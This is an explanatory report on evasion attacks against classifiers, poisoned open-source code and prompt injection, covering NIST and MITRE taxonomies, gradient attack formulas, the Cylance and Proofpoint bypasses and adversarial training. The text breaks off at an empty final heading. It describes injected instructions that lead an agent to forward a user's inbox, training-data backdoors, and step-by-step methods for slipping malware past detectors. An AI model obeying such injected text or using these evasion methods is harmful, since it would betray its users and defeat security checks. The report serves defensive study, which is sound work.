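# Prompt injection, poisoned open-source code and model evasion: how the attacks work, how they are detected and how defenders respond

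## What the three attacks are and where each one enters a system

Evasion attacks, code poisoning and prompt injection all attack a computer system through material it takes in from outside during ordinary work. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input, such as an image, an email or a program file, so that a trained machine-learning model misjudges it. In code poisoning, someone plants harmful code in an open-source repository or package, harming people who install the code, build software with it or train a model on it. In prompt injection, someone writes text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The harmful material enters when, for example, a mail server accepts a message, an installer downloads a package or an assistant opens a web page.

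A company's email system can illustrate all three attacks. The company runs a spam filter, and a spammer who picks words that keep the filter's score low is using model evasion. Staff also have an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises messages and sends replies. An incoming message containing a sentence that tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger is a prompt injection. The engineers who built the assistant used open-source software written by other people. If one of those components copies passwords and sends them elsewhere, the company has installed a poisoned package.

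### Classifiers, language models, agents and packages

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers train it on examples that people have labelled, instead of writing the rules by hand. The training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Many classifiers give each new input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

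Attackers can target a model during training or once it is in use. Changing the training examples changes the model for everyone who uses it later. An attacker who can only send inputs to the finished model has to find one that it gets wrong, and the model stays the same.

A large language model is also produced by training, but its output is text. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text so far, called its context. In a typical product, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation to date and any documents the software has fetched to help with the answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace many weaknesses of such products to the fact that data and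 instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or browsing. The surrounding software sends the context to the model, runs any tool the output requests with the inputs the model chose, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Every web page or file that a tool returns therefore becomes part of the context, even if an outsider wrote it. The tools also determine how much damage an attack can do. If an agent has access to a mailbox, an attack could make it send the emails to someone else, which is worse than the bad answer a chatbot without tools might give.

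Packages are bundles of reusable code. Programmers download them from a registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), and a package's source code usually sits in a public repository. When a program needs a package to work, that package is its dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, and installation tools usually fetch the whole chain automatically, so a programmer who asks for one package may receive dozens by authors they have never heard of. Some packages also carry an install script, which is code that runs on the user's machine during installation, before the package is used.

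### The definitions

In an evasion attack, the attacker produces an adversarial example, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. "Testing sample" here means any input the model receives after training. In the strongest form of the attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong answer the model gives. The change to an image is often so slight that a person still sees what was there before, but evasion doesn't require a slight change. A spam email, for example, need not resemble any earlier email as long as it gets past the filter and still sells the product.

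The same glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. Concatenation means joining texts end to end. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a resource the model will read. In the indirect case, the user is often the person harmed. Jailbreaking, which aims to make a model produce output its developer has restricted, overlaps with direct injection but is narrower.

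The boundary between evasion and prompt injection is partly a matter of custom. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, puts both under one heading in *Input threats*, since in both an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed system. An earlier OWASP page, *Threats through use*, acknowledges that getting a generative model past its safeguards also amounts to fooling a model with input, but notes that people tend to call this direct prompt injection. The distinction is still useful in practice because an evaded classifier can only return a wrong answer from a fixed list, whereas an injected agent can do anything its tools permit. An attacker may also need to use both, because many products screen incoming text for injections with a second model, which is a classifier that the attacker can try to evade.

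"Repository code poisoning" has no entry in NIST's glossary, and the phrase covers two routes that work quite differently.

In one route, an attacker gets harmful code into a package or repository, a programmer or automated build system installs it, and the code runs with that person's or system's permissions. This need not involve machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues mostly leave this route aside because they think attacks that resemble ordinary intrusions belong in traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They note, however, that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including its reliance on third-party dependencies.

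In the other route, a model learns from harmful code. This is data poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Developers of code-writing models collect public repositories in bulk, so an attacker can plant harmful code in some of them and hope that the trained model will reproduce it. The code doesn't have to run on the developer's machine, and it causes harm only if the model later suggests insecure code and a programmer accepts it. Vassilev and colleagues cite models that suggest insecure code as one example of what an attacker may achieve by poisoning only a relatively small portion of the dataset. A poisoned model can also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

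The difference matters most when someone has to clean up. A registry can delete a harmful package, and investigators can read its code. A trained model offers neither remedy in the same form: its parameters are numbers that nobody can audit as they would audit source code, and the learned behaviour can outlast the data. (A repository may also hold text addressed to a coding agent that reads it. That text is indirect prompt injection, even though it arrives in a repository, because its effect depends on a model following it as an instruction.)

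### Where NIST, MITRE and Google place them

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models, then sorts the attacks on each by the property they violate. Evasion is listed under predictive AI as an integrity violation, meaning that it makes the system work against its intended purpose. Prompt injection is listed under generative AI, where it appears in every category. Data poisoning appears under both types of AI.

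MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, instead arranges its catalogue by the steps of an intrusion. The catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims (such as reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration), and a much longer list of techniques for achieving them. "Evade AI Model" is a technique against predictive AI. "LLM Prompt Injection" has direct, indirect and "triggered" forms. In the triggered form, an injected prompt takes effect when a user action or system event sets it off. Code poisoning is spread across "Malicious Package", "Training Data Poisoning" and "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which has separate headings for software and data.

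ATLAS describes evasion, prompt injection and supply-chain compromise as techniques that can give an attacker initial access. A faked face that passes a biometric check lets an intruder in, an injected prompt gives a foothold in a language model, and a compromised component lets the attacker in through the software that contains it. Theft or sabotage then follows. ATLAS is still changing considerably. MITRE (2026) reported in May that one project had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to it.

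Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and locates 15 risks among them (Curry and Beanish, 2025, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*). Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists Data Poisoning, Model Source Tampering, Prompt Injection and Model Evasion as four separate risks. Poisoned code that runs fits best under Model Source Tampering, which Google's *Risk Self Assessment* compares to tampering with traditional software code. Google adds that the risk passes down through many layers of dependencies, and gives the example of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. An attack on PyTorch's nightly build, the version its developers release daily for testing, led users' machines to install a compromised dependency that ran a malicious program.

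SAIF's advice on defence distinguishes between the two routes. According to Curry and Beanish, cleaning the training data is a control against Data Poisoning, while keeping an inventory of all data, code and models helps against both Data Poisoning and Model Source Tampering. An ordinary poisoned package, such as one that steals passwords from a web developer who uses no AI, fits awkwardly in any of these schemes because they are all meant to catalogue threats to AI systems. Most of the evidence on such packages comes from software security research, which has its own ways of measuring.

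The table sets the attacks side by side, with both routes of code poisoning and both forms of prompt injection on separate lines.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | Who or what it misleads | What the attacker must be able to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input, such as an image, message or file | During use, when the model processes that input | The classifier, and anyone who relies on its verdict | The model's input; the chance to test inputs on the model helps |
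| Code poisoning, where the code runs | A package, a repository or one of its dependencies | When someone installs, builds or runs the software | The programmer or build system that takes the code for genuine | A place to publish: a registry account, a maintainer's account or a project that accepts contributions |
| Code poisoning, where a model learns from the code | Public code that a developer will collect for training | In training, with the effect showing later in the model's suggestions | The model, and then the programmer who accepts its code | Repositories from which the training data comes |
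| Direct prompt injection | The message that the attacker types as a user | During use | The language model | An ordinary user's access |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, email, document or tool result | During use, when the model reads it | The language model, often at its user's expense | Any source that the application reads |

### How to describe an attacker

Researchers specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, because a claim that a system is secure or that an attack works means little without them.

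An old scheme from computer security sorts attacks by goal. An attack on availability stops people from using a system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy (confidentiality, in traditional security) extracts information. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on output. A single technique can serve several goals. Text hidden in a web page might set a model to work on a long, pointless task, make it misreport the page's contents, or have it send the user's data to the attacker.

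Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box covers the cases between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial system, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case. For the same reason, they value adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts to defeat a particular defence. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks, called static attacks, may fail once someone studies how it works.

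Keeping a model secret protects it less than these labels might suggest. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and then try them on the real target, where they often work too. Attackers can also query the target directly, and the recent methods that Vassilev and colleagues review typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attackers need no mathematics, as in a study the same review describes of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal logins. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

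Access, which NIST's taxonomy calls capability, describes what an attacker can control or query. The main kinds are control over training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the libraries it uses, the inputs it receives, and outside resources that it reads. Query access, the ability to submit inputs and see results, is the most widely available because services sell it to their customers. Some kinds of access are easier to get than they sound. Large training sets often consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired domain on such a list can replace what the next developer downloads. An attacker may gain control over an outside resource just by sending someone an email.

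### How to read a detection rate

Makers of detectors for these attacks often quote the share of malicious items that their product catches. To predict its daily workload, a security team also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the detector wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious.

Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 emails, packages or documents, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 99 true alarms, plus 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless items, so only about 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real. An analyst will find, on average, one attack in every hundred alerts, and may well stop checking carefully before reaching it.

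In general, if p is the base rate, d the share of malicious items caught and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

The same detector can look excellent in a laboratory. If half the items in the test are malicious, 99% of its alarms will be real, because p is 0.5 instead of 0.0001. For about half of the alarms to be real in the original example, the detector's makers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% while still catching 99% of the attacks. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since catching all of them would add only one true alarm. This is why Vassilev and colleagues list very low error rates of both kinds among the special demands of using machine learning for security.

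The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. A false-positive rate that is acceptable when a detector sends doubtful packages to a human reviewer may be ruinous when a detector automatically deletes email or blocks an installation.

Attack success rates need similar care because researchers count them in two ways. Some report the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and others report the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds against a defence on 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The 63% is the relevant figure unless the defender can spot and block an attacker after the first failure, in which case the 1% is.

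## How evasion attacks fool classifiers, 2004 to 2020

Researchers first studied evasion closely in spam filters. By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that machine learning had no systematic answer to this. Some learning algorithms allowed for data that drifts over time, but none for data that changes in response to the classifier, as spam did.

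### Adding good words to spam

A typical filter of the period was linear. It gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, the weight was the logarithm of how much more often the word appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. A word 12 times as common in spam got about +2.5, and a word nearly twice as common in legitimate mail got about −0.6.

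Suppose the threshold is 3. A message containing "prize" (+2.5) and "claim" (+1.5) scores 4.0, and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" (−0.6) and "invoice" (−0.7), the score falls to 2.7, and the message gets through with its offer intact.

Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game in which the spammer earns something from each delivered message but every change has a cost. The message above has to lose at least 1.0 point. Deleting "claim" would be enough but would weaken the sales pitch, and neither "meeting" nor "invoice" is enough alone. The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score enough, or no change if that set costs more than a delivered message is worth. Finding the exact set is computationally hard, so the paper gives a fast approximate method. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best move, and in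 their experiments it could greatly outperform a standard one. However, they assumed that the spammer knows the filter's weights and that each side knows the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear classifier without full knowledge of it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how effectively an outsider could attack two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

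An attacker with no access to the filter has to guess which words will get spam past it. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers had already used so many that the words had become a sign of spam. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. When they came from the best source for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 got half past the maximum entropy filter. But an attacker wouldn't know which source was best, and the one that worked best against naive Bayes required 735 words against maximum entropy.

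Sending test messages to the filter helps the attacker a lot. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one blocked message, then turns the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last version to pass and the first to be blocked differ by a single word, so both normally score close to the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one by one, to that first blocked version. Any word that gets it through is a good word, and a longer search finds the strongest ones. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through and how many test messages were needed to find them.

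| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from word frequencies | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Searching for the strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

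On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate. Yet nine words were enough to defeat it half the time, because it gave some words very large negative weights. Accuracy on ordinary data was therefore a poor guide to resistance to attack.

Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

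Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. In their test, the strongest words made the maximum entropy filter block 99.94% less spam, and retraining on examples of the attack brought the amount blocked back to about its original level. But they tested the retrained filter against the same word lists, so they could only hope that operators would retrain faster than spammers found new words.

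### Following the gradient

In a linear filter, "meeting" has a weight of −0.6 in every message. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker has to work out which way to push each input. The attacker can do this with the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient has one number per feature (a pixel's brightness, say), giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. During training, developers use the gradient for the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker computes the gradient for the input and changes the input to raise the loss.

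In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked several widely used kinds of classifier with a gradient-based method and found them easy to evade, including ones that detect malicious PDF files. They proposed that designers use the method to compare classifiers under attack before choosing one.

In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that networks for recognising images had the same weakness, and they named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

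minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1. Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They solved this approximately and succeeded on every image they tried. One well-known photograph classifier labelled a whole series of altered pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right.

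Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. Let g be the gradient ∇L of the loss L at the input x, and let the attacker change each feature by at most ε. For a small change η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker can maximise each term separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice of ηᵢ is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. The altered input is therefore

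x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

a formula known as the fast gradient sign method. Take three features with gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.05) and ε = 0.1. The attacker changes the features by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss rises by about 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.065. The third feature moves as far as the first, even though it matters much less, because the only limit is on how far each feature may move.

With ε = 0.25, a network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Networks of this kind ordinarily misread about 1% of digits. A change of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read the altered digits because nearly every pixel starts out either black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's answer for a photograph with an ε of only 0.007.

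They also explained why so small a change can do so much. Suppose the model's score is simply a weighted sum of n features. The gradient of the score is then the list of weights, and the step shifts the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is

0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0.

That would have been enough to close the gap in the spam example, though each feature contributes only 0.001. If the attacker moved each feature up or down at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.03. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so knowing which way to move each feature helps most for inputs with many features, such as photographs.

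Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because their components behave almost linearly, which also makes them easy to train. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as isolated "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an input steadily along the gradient's direction, the network kept misclassifying it over a wide range.

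Later measurements complicated the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs fall into many small regions and the output is exactly linear within each. The linear explanation would predict that an image and its adversarial example share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses significantly more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsified the explanation's basic assumption. But a function can keep rising across many regions if their slopes are similar, so many small changes may still add up to a large one even when the function is not exactly linear.

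Bends in the function do limit what one step can achieve, because the gradient at the starting point may mislead further along. An attacker can take several smaller steps instead and recompute the gradient after each. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with this extension in 2016. The following year Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a version called projected gradient descent the usual yardstick, and they also used it to generate examples for adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacks on itself. Each step has the form

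xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where α is the size of the step. The projection Π returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. The other pixels can go on changing, and this one can come down again if its gradient changes sign. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

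### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker without access to a model's parameters can compute gradients on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between digit classifiers. Examples made for a network with 200 units per layer fooled one with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of larger average size fooled neither. Some examples also transferred between networks that shared no training data.

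Those were the smallest changes that worked on the original model. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed much larger changes, and their examples transferred much more often. They combined twelve networks into an ensemble. Examples aimed at just one network gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples aimed at all twelve. However, the networks shared a design and a training set, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against someone else's model.

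Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool the others. They compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier and found that, when both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed less often, 54.3% of the time, with a radial basis function network, which responds to closeness to learned points instead of summing weighted features. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

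An attacker can also probe the target directly. If the target returns a score, the attacker records it once with one feature raised slightly and again with that feature lowered slightly. The difference between the scores, divided by the distance between the two inputs, estimates one entry of the gradient. With 1,000 features, a single gradient takes 2,000 queries. Random search avoids these queries by trying random changes and keeping those that improve the score. Dreadnode, which offers software for attacking models in tests, recommends random search for images in its documentation and warns that estimating gradients takes many queries when inputs have many features.

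When a classifier returns only a label, an attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the one they want misclassified for as long as the label stays wrong. Lowd and Meek used the same idea with their pair of nearly identical emails, because yes-or-no answers are enough to locate the boundary. Hiding the scores therefore forces an attacker to make more queries but doesn't prevent the attack.

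The same substitution works on files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and suggested that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. In its tests, trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient already showed which bytes mattered.

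### Why programs are harder to alter than pictures

These methods suit images unusually well because a pixel can take any value in its range, regardless of its neighbours, and the result is still an image. Programs break more easily, since changing a single byte can alter an instruction or an address and make the file crash.

Many malware detectors also work from features computed from the file, such as the libraries it uses or the text it contains. An attacker following the gradient may find that raising one feature and lowering another would reduce the score, even though no working program has that combination. The attacker then has a list of numbers that fools the model but no file that produces it. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of actual files the problem space.

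An attack in the problem space has to change the program while keeping it running and doing its harmful work. The change also has to survive any cleaning the detector does before analysis, and it should not make the file look suspicious in some other way. Harmless code inserted to add one favourable feature usually adds others as side effects, which makes the attack harder.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) sets out necessary and sufficient conditions for problem-space attacks to exist. It also presents an automated attack that took less than two minutes on average to turn a piece of malware into a variant that evaded a state-of-the-art classifier, even one hardened against attack. The constraints on modifying real malware rule out many of the changes a gradient would suggest, but they don't protect a detector from an attacker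 with a tool this fast.

Attackers usually find it easier to add material than to remove it. Malware needs its harmful parts, just as spam needs its offer, but a file can often carry extra content that never runs. (When the scanner is a language model, that content can include text addressed to it.) A detector that treats harmless-looking content as evidence that a file is safe therefore has the same weakness as the 2005 spam filters. In 2019, researchers found this weakness in two commercial products.

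### Cylance and Proofpoint

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to score program files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. The network used about 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended on the strings (pieces of text) in it. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber took the product apart and found that strings from one popular video game pushed the score strongly towards harmless.

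The model treated strings from one harmless game as evidence that a file was harmless. Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had put the game on a list of exceptions, perhaps after false alarms, and had then retrained the model in a way that made it favour the game's strings. Adding those strings to a malicious file did not change what the file did, but it could change the file's score completely. One password-stealing tool's score went from −852 to 999.

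Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). SC Media reported that the company also disputed the description "universal bypass". The attack needed little effort or skill because attackers did not have to rewrite the malware.

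Cylance released a fix on July 21, three days after it learned of the problem. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, because the flaw was an example of a weakness common to machine-learning classifiers. In September Skylight Cyber said its method still worked on the home edition.

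The other case concerned the email security company Proofpoint, whose product wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used a collection of scored emails to train a copy of the scoring model. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the product scored each word and labelled a message as spam if the total was too low. By studying the copy, an outsider could learn which words raised the score and add them to a malicious email.

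Proofpoint's filter had the same weakness as the Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek had trained 14 years earlier. It credited words without regard to the purpose of the message. But the words were now easier to find, because the headers held actual scores, which give an attacker far more information than a yes-or-no verdict, and the attacker could test ideas on the copy without alerting the company. MITRE ATLAS therefore advises operators to reveal less precise scores and to limit the number of queries.

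Proofpoint disputed how much the finding mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company said that the copied score was an intermediate one that did not directly decide what to block. It also said that the engine detected only spam, not malware, that its spam rules changed every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can copy a scoring model from its outputs, but weaker evidence that the copy would have got harmful mail delivered to a typical customer.

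### Whether real attackers use gradients

Skylight Cyber's researchers had the entire Cylance model and could have tried the methods described above. Instead, they read the code, noticed the game on the list of exceptions and tried the simplest idea they had. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers typically defeat machine-learning systems with such simple tactics, and that the people who run those systems have therefore not made defences from academic research a priority.

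The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients. They then studied data from a security company's phishing-page detector. NIST's taxonomy cites this study for its cropped, masked and blurred images. Most of the pages that the detector could not classify confidently were unlike anything in its training data. A small number of others used tricks that had been known for decades.

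However, the phishing data leave out cases that could weaken the argument, because they cover only pages about which the detector was uncertain. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits produced wrong answers with very high confidence, and a phishing page that did the same would not have been among those Apruzzese and colleagues examined. The incident database has a similar limit, since a successful evasion looks like an ordinary harmless item and few victims could say how the attacker had designed it. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

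Their evidence on attackers' effort is harder to dismiss. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Most research measures effort by counting queries, which would rank the winners' attack as easier, but a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's attack.

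The system around a model also changes what an attack has to do. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries, and few items reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The sender also gets no immediate verdict, so the probing that worked on the 2005 spam filters would reveal little. Academic work has mostly studied simpler systems. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

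The argument has since spread to other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intrusions from network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It adds that outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients and that the systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. It considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. The paper takes the claim about real attackers from Apruzzese and colleagues and does not add a new search for counterexamples, so it shows only that their view has lasted.

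A defender can learn very little from the success rate of a worst-case gradient attack about how often anyone will try one. A low success rate can also mislead if the test allowed only tiny changes to the input, because the spammers, the phishers and Skylight Cyber all made changes that a person could easily have seen.

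## Defending classifiers against evasion, 2014 to 2026

Lowd and Meek's remedy for good-word spam was to retrain the filter on examples of the attack, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a similar method for neural networks, adversarial training. The developer attacks the network during training, gives the resulting adversarial examples their correct labels and trains the network on them. Adversarial training is one of the few defences of the period that still work. Researchers broke most of the others soon after publication, sometimes in a few hours.

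### Adversarial training and what it costs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem with two opposing sides:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker picks the change in S that raises the loss most, and the developer picks the parameters that keep the average loss low despite these changes.

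Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered image and 3.0 on the worst permitted alteration, while network B has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. A developer who cares only about ordinary inputs would choose A. Adversarial training leads to B because its worst-case loss is lower, even though it does slightly worse on the unaltered image.

Nobody can check every change in S, so the developer approximates the attacker's choice with projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, the training program runs several steps of the attack and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find changes with a much higher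 loss. Networks they trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly under their strongest attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network of a similar kind scores 0%. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

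Papers on robust models rarely report that second figure, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy the defence loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated it for 186 published models. Where an ordinary model of the same design was available, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and how much an attacker was allowed to change them. A fall from 95% to 87% means 13 errors per hundred ordinary inputs instead of 5, and a company would face those extra errors every day, whether or not anyone attacked it.

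Training also takes much more computing, because every step includes an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computing needed for a training step at nine times the usual when the attack takes ten steps. The network has to be larger too. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every image.

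The choice of S largely determines what the trained network can resist. If S contains only faint changes to every pixel, there is no reason to expect the network to resist a sticker that covers one corner of the picture. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits kept some resistance to changes measured in another way, but its accuracy fell sharply once changes to individual pixels slightly exceeded the training limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models, reports that measuring change in several ways exposes worst-case failures that a single measure misses.

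### How ten detectors failed

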